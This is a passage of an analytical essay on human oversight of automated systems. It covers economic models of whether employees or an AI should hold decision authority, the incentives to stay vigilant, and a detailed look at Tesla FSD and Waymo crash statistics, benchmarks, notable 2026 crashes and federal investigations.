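In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, users choose whether to buy the AI. At work, an employer often makes that choice and also decides whether the employee or the AI has the final say. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) show in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that the employee should sometimes have the final say even if the AI makes better choices.

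An employer has several possible projects. The employer's favorite is worth 1 to it, and the employee's favorite is worth slightly less, α. Other projects are bad enough that nobody would choose one blindly, and doing nothing is worth 0. The AI finds the employer's favorite with probability *r* and otherwise has nothing to recommend. The employee learns the projects' values with probability *x*, which rises with effort.

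If the employee decides, the employee's favorite goes ahead whenever the employee has found it, and the AI's recommendation is a fallback:

employer's payoff = *x*α + (1 − *x*)*r*

If the AI decides, the employee is the fallback:

employer's payoff = *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*α

If effort were the same in both cases, the employer should always let the AI decide. This would avoid a loss of *rx*(1 − α) from employees overruling the AI in favor of a project they prefer.

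But effort isn't fixed. An employee gets 1 from their favorite project and β, which is at most 1, from the employer's favorite. When the employee decides, learning what the projects are worth gains them 1 − *r*β, because without that knowledge they might still get β from the AI's choice. When the AI decides, the employee's knowledge matters only if the AI finds nothing, so it is worth 1 − *r*. That is smaller whenever β is below 1, so employees work harder when they are in charge.

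Call the employee's probability of success *x*ₚ when the person decides and *x*ₐ when the AI decides. Comparing the two payoffs shows that the employer should leave the decision to the person if:

*x*ₚ(α − *r*) > *x*ₐα(1 − *r*)

This can hold only if *r* is below α. Once the AI finds the best project often enough, no amount of extra effort justifies letting the employee overrule it. The condition is also harder to meet when the employee's interests differ a lot from the employer's, because α is then small.

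In a simplified example, let α be 0.9 and β be 0.5. The employee either searches, which takes 0.55 in effort and succeeds 80% of the time, or doesn't search. The AI finds the employer's favorite half the time. If the employee decides, searching brings an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which exceeds the effort, so the employee searches and the employer gets 0.82. If the AI decides, searching brings a gain of only 0.4, so the employee doesn't search and the employer gets 0.5.

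Giving people the final say won't motivate all of them to make an effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that they may rationally accept an AI's answer even when they are more accurate than the AI, because working out their own answer takes too much effort. Motivated people can also pursue the wrong goal. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey gives the example of biased hiring managers who have the final say over an unbiased AI, and who may read every application carefully to make a case for the person who looks like them.

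### Why a less reliable AI can be better

Suppose the employer in the last illustration can replace its AI with one that finds the best project 80% of the time. The employee's gain from searching falls to 0.48, even when the employee decides, so the employee doesn't search. The employer gets 0.80, slightly less than the 0.82 it got with the worse AI. A replacement that stopped the employee from searching would need to succeed more than 82% of the time to be worth having.

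However, the employer's payoff leaves out the employee's effort. Adding the employee's payoff gives a total of 1.12 with the worse AI and 1.20 with the better one. An employer may therefore prefer a less reliable AI even though the employer and employee together would do better with a more reliable one. The important question for public deployment is whether the employee's mistakes harm other people, whom this model leaves out.

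In practice, effort often falls gradually, and Athey and colleagues model this case. As the AI improves, the employer's payoff first falls and then rises, so the best choice is either no AI or the best one available. If α is 0.9 and the employee decides, the employer wants the AI only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time. This threshold assumes that unaided employees always find their favorite project. If they find it only 80% of the time and β is 0.5, the threshold drops to 40%.

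A less reliable AI can be better for an employer if it makes employees work much harder. But Athey and colleagues prove that the employer always prefers a more reliable AI if employees' effort responds weakly enough to its reliability, or if their interests are far enough from the employer's. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which sometimes recommends projects that employees particularly dislike so that they work harder to avoid having to accept its choice.

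*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tests whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants each. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some had one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which they had. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each application and followed its advice less automatically. They were also more accurate on average, and this difference came mostly from the more experienced recruiters.

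The difference in accuracy was small. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) puts correct decisions at 72.3% without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The weaker AI's advantage was barely statistically significant, and only on a measure that included recruiters' confidence. The recruiters also read different descriptions of the two systems, so words like "very well" may have affected them more than the accuracy figures did. The experiment is decent evidence that people make less effort with a better AI, but weak evidence that their decisions get worse.

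Collins also points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had done nothing. The employer should have removed the recruiters from that task, as Athey and colleagues recommend when an AI is reliable enough. Making the AI worse to keep people alert makes sense only if they contribute something the AI can't.

### Other ways to keep people working

Athey and colleagues model only who has authority, so the employer in their model can't pay people for being careful. Paying for accuracy may not help much. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable. Someone who approves everything such an AI produces will be right almost every time, so careful checking barely affects their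 accuracy. Firms may respond by delaying a better AI, relying on it completely or choosing a less reliable one.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that every payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem. It proposes that employers plant errors in tasks whose correct answers they already know, and pay a bonus to people who correct them. In a simple version of the model, getting someone to catch half of the AI's errors requires a reward of 5 per correct task if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks, a bonus of 10 per corrected error is enough at either error rate, and averages only 0.25 per task.

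This weakens the argument for a less reliable AI. An employer can buy the most reliable one and make it look less reliable by planting errors in a few tasks where mistakes do no harm. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the method suits document checking much better than driving, where a deliberate steering error could kill somebody.

Control can also shift between the AI and a person. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that knowing about a software agent's earlier mistakes improved predictions of later ones. One of their two tests covered 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents. An employer could therefore leave the AI in control until it makes an error, then give control to a person. In simulations, this kind of policy did better than leaving either the AI or the person in control throughout. But the simulations assume that the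 person is reliable after taking over, and both economic models were developed because that assumption is doubtful.

### What the models assume and have not measured

Both models assume the AI recognizes its own limits. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the AI never causes harm without involving the user. In the basic version of the Athey model, the AI either finds the employer's favorite project or recommends nothing. The results therefore fit a car that reliably asks for help much better than one whose driver has to notice its mistakes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers users who can judge whether an AI is good enough on average but can't tell which tasks it handles badly, so they don't know when to step in.

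Neither model includes an estimate of how quickly attention or effort falls as AI improves, although most of the results depend on it. Studies that record drivers looking away from the road don't provide one. Researchers would need to measure the harm per intervention when similar people, in similar conditions, use systems that need help at different rates. They would also need to know how many buyers are unaware of their own inattention. Nees found that most drivers think they are safer than average, but that doesn't show how much they would pay to avoid their own mistakes.

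Obidzinski and Oytana acknowledge that users in their model can't choose how often to use the AI. People may drive more when driving takes less effort. With the advanced system in the first illustration, expected harm would return to its original level if people drove 67% more. The model also includes only one AI maker. With competition, they expect companies to sell different systems to aware and unaware users, and the one for unaware users would have too little autonomy.

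Users in the model can always pay their share of the damages. Hay and Spier, whom Obidzinski and Oytana cite, found that the maker should cover whatever users can't afford. Few drivers could pay the damages for a death out of their savings. Insurance solves that problem for the victims, but it weakens the driver's financial reason to pay attention unless the insurer can observe how attentive the driver is.

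Finally, neither model includes the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models skill over time and finds that people need to do a larger share of cases themselves as AI becomes more reliable, because they get less practice from correcting its failures. For radiology, it calculates that doctors would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI to keep their unaided skill. A hospital that did this would give up most of the AI's benefit.

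## Tesla's driver-supervised system

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is software that drives a Tesla while its owner watches the road and corrects mistakes. Tesla's customers have driven 16.7 billion miles with it, so it is probably the largest trial so far of people overseeing a capable machine. The economic models had no measurement of how poorly inattentive people intervene. Tesla's figures don't isolate that either, but they show how often cars crash with FSD driving and a person supervising.

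### What the car does and what the driver does

The car monitors its surroundings with eight cameras. It steers, accelerates and brakes, changes lanes, obeys traffic lights, and handles junctions and roundabouts. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing in support of European approval, classifies FSD as Level 2 on the driving automation scale published by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for watching for anything the car handles wrongly and responding to it. The level doesn't measure how well the car drives.

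The driver therefore has to monitor the car constantly and has little time to intervene. At 65 mph, a car covers about 29 metres a second. If FSD fails to slow for a queue 100 metres ahead, hard braking will use about 60 of those metres, so the driver has less than a second and a half to decide. The driver also has a reason to hesitate, because the car usually brakes. As the software improves, waiting seems more sensible, which leaves the driver less time if the car has missed the queue.

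A camera in the cabin tracks the driver's face and eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings and eventually slows to a stop. But Digital Trends (2026) points out that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

Tesla also asked European regulators to let the car begin manoeuvres such as lane changes even while it is warning the driver to pay attention. It argued that such warnings are rare, since only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America began within seven seconds after a warning. That is still almost 13 million lane changes, and the percentage doesn't account for inattentive drivers whom the camera missed.

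Tesla's public statements have not always matched the manual. The company added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) after experts and regulators complained that it was misleading. In December 2025, when asked whether drivers could text while using FSD, chief executive Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

### How the benchmark changes the result

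Tesla Mag, a French site for Tesla owners, recorded the figures that Tesla published in October 2026. Over twelve months in North America, cars using FSD drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, or one every 6.0 million miles. A major collision is a crash that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. The last column below shows how many crashes each benchmark's rate would give over the same 9.48 billion miles.

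| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage | Major collisions in 9.48 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle (Tesla's estimate) | 660,164 | 9.1 times | 14,400 |
| People in older Teslas without active safety features | 845,915 | 7.1 times | 11,200 |
| People in Teslas with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 3.0 times | 4,700 |
| FSD with a supervising driver | 6,006,200 | – | 1,579 |

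FSD appears to prevent about 12,800 major collisions a year compared with the average US vehicle, but about 3,100 compared with people driving similar Teslas by hand. The difference of about 9,700 is due to the age of the cars, the kind of people who buy them, and active safety features that also work while a person drives, such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings.

The threefold figure is the relevant one for a regulator deciding whether to permit FSD, who needs to know what happens when owners switch it on. The ninefold figure might interest someone replacing a twelve-year-old car, but that person could get much of the benefit from a different new car. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, made the same correction to an earlier edition of Tesla's figures, which reduced FSD's advantage on highways from 5.9 times to 1.8 times.

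The US average has other problems. Tesla calculates it by dividing the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Many such crashes set off no airbag, so the average includes milder collisions than Tesla counts for its own cars. Koopman considers this a potentially significant bias in Tesla's favor. The average is also biased in the other direction, because Americans don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could push the average either way.

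Company representatives have nevertheless used this kind of comparison to make large claims. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* describes a 2026 Reuters investigation into Musk's claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters found that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with all American crashes, including minor ones. This differs from the method Tesla now publishes, which uses tow-away crashes, but the mismatch is of the same kind. A Tesla policy manager also told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, a figure that assumes every vehicle in the United States is replaced with a Tesla using FSD.

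### The driver's share of the record

Tesla's figures measure the system's performance with a driver supervising it. The company says the driver's ability to take over and the camera that keeps the driver engaged both contribute to the safety record.

The record of ordinary owners already includes their bad interventions, so it is the right measure for deciding whether to sell the supervised car, but not for deciding whether to remove the driver. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) reports that Musk is preparing to turn hundreds of thousands of existing Teslas into fully automatic vehicles.

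How often the car would crash on its own depends on what share of crashes its drivers prevent. If they prevent two out of every three major collisions, the car alone would crash about as often as a person driving a similar Tesla. If they prevent nine out of ten, it would crash every 600,000 miles, slightly more often than Tesla estimates the average US vehicle does. The October figures don't show which is more likely. Goodall could at least count takeovers in the Californian test cars, though not every takeover prevents a crash.

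Tesla's European tests don't settle whether supervised FSD is safer than manual driving. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. At the crash rates of manually driven Teslas in North America, drivers would have about 1.5 collisions of any recorded severity over that distance, with a one-in-five chance of having none. Test engineers also probably watch the car more closely than ordinary drivers do.

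### Easier roads

Owners use FSD more on highways, where all drivers crash less. Tesla's European filing gives crash rates by road type for January to October 2025, which makes it possible to correct for this. The FSD rates cover cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, and the rates for human drivers cover cars with active safety features.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles |
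|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Other main roads | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Busy town streets | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Residential and access roads | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 |

On the raw totals, FSD crashed about 2.5 times less often than people did. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as people, with its crash rate on each type of road unchanged, it would have crashed about 1.9 times less often. The same proportional correction would reduce the threefold advantage of October 2026 to about 2.3 times, although the mix of roads may have changed since.

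Driving conditions can differ even on roads of the same type. Tesla says that it can't adjust these figures for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and it warns against treating them as causal estimates. Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If someone takes over for twenty miles of freezing fog, those dangerous miles count as manual driving, which makes FSD's record look better and the manual record look worse. Koopman also suspects that people who pay for FSD are older, more affluent and more careful than other Tesla owners.

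Such differences could explain the whole advantage only if manual miles were almost twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road, for reasons unrelated to the software. Careful drivers alone probably couldn't account for that, since Goodall's crash rate for all driving is only about 1.5 times the rate for the model driver. Careful drivers combined with good weather and light traffic might. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. Tesla indeed hasn't proved that FSD is safer, but the corrected figures still make some benefit more likely than none.

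Tesla could measure FSD's overall effect on crashes by giving free subscriptions to randomly chosen owners and comparing all of their crashes, with FSD on or off, with those of owners who didn't get one. It would then no longer matter whether a dangerous mile was recorded as driven by FSD or by hand. The comparison would also include any additional crashes that happened because owners became worse at driving by hand.

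### Crashes that don't count, or don't appear

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact. This sensibly includes cases where the driver grabs the wheel too late. Federal rules require companies to report crashes if the system was active in the 30 seconds before impact, and Koopman argues that Tesla's shorter window hides some of FSD's failures. Average takeover times reach almost 20 seconds in some driving studies, so a confused driver could take over, struggle for six seconds and crash, and Tesla would not attribute the crash to FSD.

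This problem is probably not large enough to reverse the result by itself. Cancelling a twofold advantage would require about as many crashes between five and 30 seconds after FSD switched off as in the whole period that Tesla counts.

The count of major collisions may omit some serious crashes. Koopman knows of several fatal ones in which Tesla says it received no data because the impact had destroyed the car's equipment. Such omissions make FSD look safer in a comparison with government statistics, but they should affect manually driven Teslas in much the same way. The same goes for collisions that don't set off an airbag. Tesla notes that some fatal crashes are hard for sensors to detect, depending on what the car hits. These probably involve mainly pedestrians and cyclists, because hitting one may barely slow a car. If FSD and human drivers differ in how often they hit pedestrians, the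 count might not show it.

Tesla publishes no death rate for FSD. It says the automatic crash reports don't record whether anyone died. Koopman replies that the company must report known injuries and deaths to the government anyway, and could use data from its insurance business.

The government's crash records would help outsiders fill these gaps if they could read them. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all reported crashes involving driver-assistance systems, or nearly 4,000. This is partly because its customers use these systems so much. But Tesla has blacked out the crash description in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. Without the descriptions, nobody outside Tesla and the government can say how often the car failed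 to give a warning and how often the driver ignored one.

### Can people watch a machine that rarely fails?

In *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles* (2019), the psychologist Peter Hancock doubts that systems like FSD can rely on their drivers. He calls people "magnificently disqualified" for staying alert while a machine drives and taking over when it fails. In a reply, *Pitfalls of automation* (2019), the engineer Joost de Winter objects that Hancock dwells on the crashes automation causes and ignores those it prevents. De Winter admits that his own earlier work was one-sided in the same way.

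Hancock's view belongs to a tradition that goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*. Besides the loss of practice, Bainbridge pointed out that if engineers give a decision to a computer because it decides better than people do, the person monitoring it is poorly placed to know which of its decisions are wrong. This is especially a problem for AI that outperforms its users. An FSD driver who sees the car do something odd has to work out whether the car has made a mistake or noticed something the driver hasn't.

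De Winter's best argument is that automation makes a driver's lapse less likely to cause a crash. A driver who fails to notice a stopped car will hit it when driving by hand, but with automation, the same lapse leads to a crash only if the software also fails to detect the car. People are already distracted when they drive by hand, so automation should help even if it makes them less attentive.

This holds for hazards that were on the road anyway, but software can also create hazards by steering or braking wrongly. Suppose an unaided driver meets 100 hazards and misses 1% of them, which causes one crash. Software that fails on 5% of those hazards leaves five for the driver to catch. If it also creates ten hazards, the driver has 15 to catch, and automation reduces crashes only if the driver misses fewer than one in 15, or about 6.7%. If it created no hazards, the limit would be 20%.

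Drivers in this example could become more than six times as likely to miss a hazard before automation made them less safe overall. Hancock's claim that people monitor badly is therefore compatible with de Winter's claim that automation saves lives. The dispute is over how much attention falls and how often the software creates dangers that an unaided driver would never face.

The classic vigilance experiments don't settle how far attention falls. De Winter takes them to show that people miss faint signals, like Mackworth's, but reliably notice clear ones. Loeb and Binford's listeners kept noticing the louder sounds for 100 minutes.

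Some of FSD's errors, such as a sudden swerve, are obvious. Others are much harder to notice because the car fails to do something. A car that has missed a red light behaves, for several seconds, like one that is about to brake. A driver monitoring the car is therefore much more likely to notice the swerve than the missed light, although the swerve may leave less time to respond.

De Winter also cites a 2008 military study in which operators spotted targets along a route faster when the vehicle drove itself, because they had more attention to spare. Soldiers on a mission have a reason to keep scanning, and de Winter concedes that ordinary drivers may not.

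Newer studies record where drivers look. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers looked at the road 75% of the time when driving by hand and 41% of the time when the car drove, so they looked elsewhere about 2.4 times as much. If missed hazards rose in the same proportion, the hypothetical automation above would still be worth having. But the total time spent looking away can mislead, because one ten-second glance at a phone is far more dangerous than ten one-second glances at a mirror.

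Cai and colleagues put 34 people in a simulator built around a real Peugeot and gave them no other task. Participants mostly watched the road when they were driving, but spent long periods looking at a tablet that displayed the car's status when it drove itself. The simulated car alerted them when they had to take over, so watching the tablet was fairly sensible. Doing the same with FSD would be dangerous because it may give no warning.

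Tesla has evidence to the contrary. On highways in 2025, its cabin cameras detected a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD on as with it off. Supervising may be less tiring than driving, but people may also use FSD when they are already less tired, or the monitoring may prompt them to sit up before they show any signs.

The change in FSD's crash rate over time may be the best available test of whether driver complacency cancels improvements in the software. Between 2024 and 2025, major collisions per mile fell by 43% on busy town streets, even as drivers took over less often, so the improvements there outweighed any loss of attention. On highways, where the system was already most reliable, the rate rose by 17%, although chance could easily explain that. The highway figures are consistent with complacency beginning to cancel the gains, but also with highway software barely improving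 that year or less careful owners starting to use FSD.

If supervision is the weak point, designers could change how the driver and the car divide the work. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether the two should take turns or steer together, each feeling the other's forces through the wheel. They disagree about which is better overall, but agree that taking turns works best in simple surroundings and steering together works best in moderately complex ones. By that standard, FSD's turn-taking suits an empty highway better than a busy town.

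### Two crashes in 2026

Just before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. Officers investigating an earlier fatal crash had blocked four lanes with cones and flares. The car hit a parked patrol vehicle and seriously injured the two officers inside. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on.

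If this is true, the car failed to recognize a lit roadblock, the cabin monitoring failed to wake the driver or stop the car in time, and the driver, who was supposed to catch the first error, could not. But the main evidence is the driver's statement. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact, though the car's data logs could show whether it was. The California Highway Patrol had released neither the car's model nor its software version.

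A fatal crash four months earlier shows why the logs matter. On June 19, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, failed to turn at a junction, crossed a lawn and broke through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver told police that FSD had been on. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", and that he said he had passed out.

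The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents, recovered the car's data. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The override makes it likely that the driver caused the crash and the software didn't, as several headlines stated. But the board has not yet determined the probable cause, and its findings don't explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

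The Katy crash is therefore poor evidence that FSD drives badly. It is better evidence that a person can make a working system dangerous by intervening, a risk that people will overlook if they treat human intervention only as a safeguard. Tesla could also count the crash against FSD in its own statistics if the system was still active at any time in the five seconds before impact.

Neither crash is much evidence of how common such events are. FSD had more than four major collisions a day in the year to October 2026, and these two drew attention because they were unusual. It is also unclear what the drivers would have done without the system. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of an ordinary car will probably crash, so FSD may well protect people who would have driven home exhausted anyway. But it increases the danger if exhausted people drive because they have it, when they would otherwise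 have stopped for the night. Koopman mentions many anecdotes about drunk people relying on FSD, and it is similarly unclear whether they would have driven without it.

### The federal investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has two main investigations of FSD. One, opened in October 2024, concerns its performance in fog, glare and dust. In March 2026, NHTSA moved it to an "engineering analysis", the stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Investigators are examining whether the car detects that its cameras can't see properly and whether it warns the driver in time. The agency has said the available data raise concerns about both.

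If the car can't detect that its cameras have lost sight of the road, it can't warn the driver to take over. The driver then has to judge what the cameras can see, which is very hard from behind the wheel.

NHTSA opened the other investigation in October 2025, after reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. AP counts 58 incidents, including more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. Digital Trends' timeline from October 2026 lists no outcome for either investigation.

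Tesla could face a recall even if its cars crash less often overall because, as Koopman notes, NHTSA can act against a specific behavior that creates an unreasonable risk. This test differs from the break-even condition and is arguably a useful addition to it, since a company can often fix one dangerous behavior without losing the benefits of the rest of the system.

NHTSA is also investigating the Katy crash. This is one of 46 special investigations it has opened over the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. In June 2026, two senators asked the agency whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the data behind them.

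At least one inquiry has ended in Tesla's favor. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* reports that on December 4, 2026, NHTSA rejected a petition claiming that an electronic fault made Teslas accelerate by themselves. The agency found that driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, was the likely cause. The decision covers cars built between 2013 and 2023 and does not bear directly on FSD or the 2025 car in Katy.

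The most relevant precedent is the recall of Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. An update sent over the internet made the warnings more prominent and allowed the car to suspend part of the system for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later, NHTSA began to investigate whether the remedy worked, because cars with the update were still crashing. A Florida jury has since found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash. The verdict of about $243 million gives the company a financial reason to do more than make warnings more prominent.

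## Waymo's driverless taxis and their remote helpers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software is unsure, it can stop the car and send a question to a person in an office, possibly on another continent. Nobody has to keep watching the road as a Tesla owner does, and a stopped car usually gives the helper time to think. Waymo's crash data are also much better than Tesla's. They show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance, but provide little evidence of how well the remote helpers do their job.

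### Two comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's September 2026 figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
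|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 440 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |

The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. It also leaves out any crash for which Waymo hasn't yet obtained the police report.

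To build the human benchmark, Waymo starts with police records from the counties where it operates and keeps only passenger vehicles on non-freeway streets. It then counts crashed vehicles rather than collisions, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for each of them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each driver has had one crash in 100 miles, but counting collisions would give a rate of one in 200 miles.

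Waymo makes two further adjustments. It raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

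Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took a different approach for the insurers' institute IIHS. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars to the federal government, while human drivers often leave much worse crashes unreported. The researchers collected 977 reported incidents from 2021 to 2024 and discarded about a quarter, mostly because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road, or no real crash had happened. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

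Waymo cars without a human driver had 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

Deciding which crashes to count is subjective, but the researchers probably erred against Waymo. They counted every crash they marked "maybe", and federal reports mentioned police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they classed as clearly reportable. Their overall human crash rate also weights each city by how much humans drive there, while Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles instead changes the gap between Waymo and human drivers only from 68% to 67%.

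Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human total, whereas Teoh and colleagues remove minor crashes from Waymo's total. The two methods give almost the same reduction in injury crashes, which is good evidence that differences in reporting don't explain the reduction.

### Why San Francisco gives two answers

The agreement is weaker within individual cities. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means almost nothing because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, so one fewer Waymo crash would have meant a reduction of nearly half. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

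The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. Waymo's cars had 25 crashes there, and human drivers would have had about 38. Because these numbers are small, the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 58%. Yet Waymo's own data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest of any city.

Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the low figure. The study's numbers support this. Human drivers had injury crashes about as often in the San Francisco area as in Phoenix, but only a third as many reported crashes without injuries. Probably a smaller share of minor crashes there is reported to the police, which makes human drivers in San Francisco look safer than they are. Arizona's lower reporting threshold, $300 of damage against $1,000 in California, widens the gap,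 but Los Angeles has California's threshold and still has twice San Francisco's rate. For injury crashes alone, the study's data show a 76% reduction in San Francisco, but this is based on only five crashes.

The remaining disagreement comes from the human benchmark, as the table shows. All figures are injury crashes per million miles. The second column divides the IIHS rate by 0.68 to correct for unreported crashes, as Waymo does.

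| City | Human drivers, IIHS | Human drivers, IIHS corrected | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars, Waymo's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS's agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high. Geography probably explains most of the difference, because the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives most weight to the crowded streets where its taxis drive.

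Waymo's approach is better suited to estimating what happens when a driverless taxi replaces a car on those streets. But the overall result depends heavily on whether its adjustment is right, because San Francisco supplies more than half of the human drivers' injury crashes in the comparison. Replacing Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with the corrected IIHS rate lowers the overall reduction from 82% to 71%, which is still large and probably an underestimate.

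### What the crash figures leave open

Streetsblog SF also objects, in its headline, that human drivers set a very low standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating them doesn't make a car "safe". If Goodall's attentive model driver also has 33% fewer of the crashes measured here, Waymo has about 73% fewer injury crashes than that driver on Waymo's own figures, and about half as many crashes overall on the IIHS figures. The only result that would put Waymo level with that driver is the one from San Francisco, which is doubtful.

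The age of the cars matters much less than it did for Tesla. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models driven by people.

Empty taxis make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars had nobody inside, and 81% of their crashes caused no injury, compared with 55% for cars carrying passengers. If the empty cars had been occupied and their crashes had followed the same pattern as the others, Waymo's 81% reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74%. Exposing fewer people to danger is a benefit, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive better. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments is similar, at 82%.

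Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Among those involving two vehicles where Teoh and colleagues could tell which vehicle hit the other, the other driver hit the Waymo in 13 cases and the Waymo hit the other vehicle in two. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers were, although that difference could be due to chance. This is the opposite of what one might expect of cars that stop unexpectedly.

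Neither comparison establishes how Waymo's taxis affect the number of deaths. Human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, at the rate in the IIHS data. The institute's researchers found none for Waymo up to the end of 2024, but human drivers would have had only about one over the distance Waymo had driven by then. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure and doesn't publish them separately, because it considers the distance too short for a reliable comparison.

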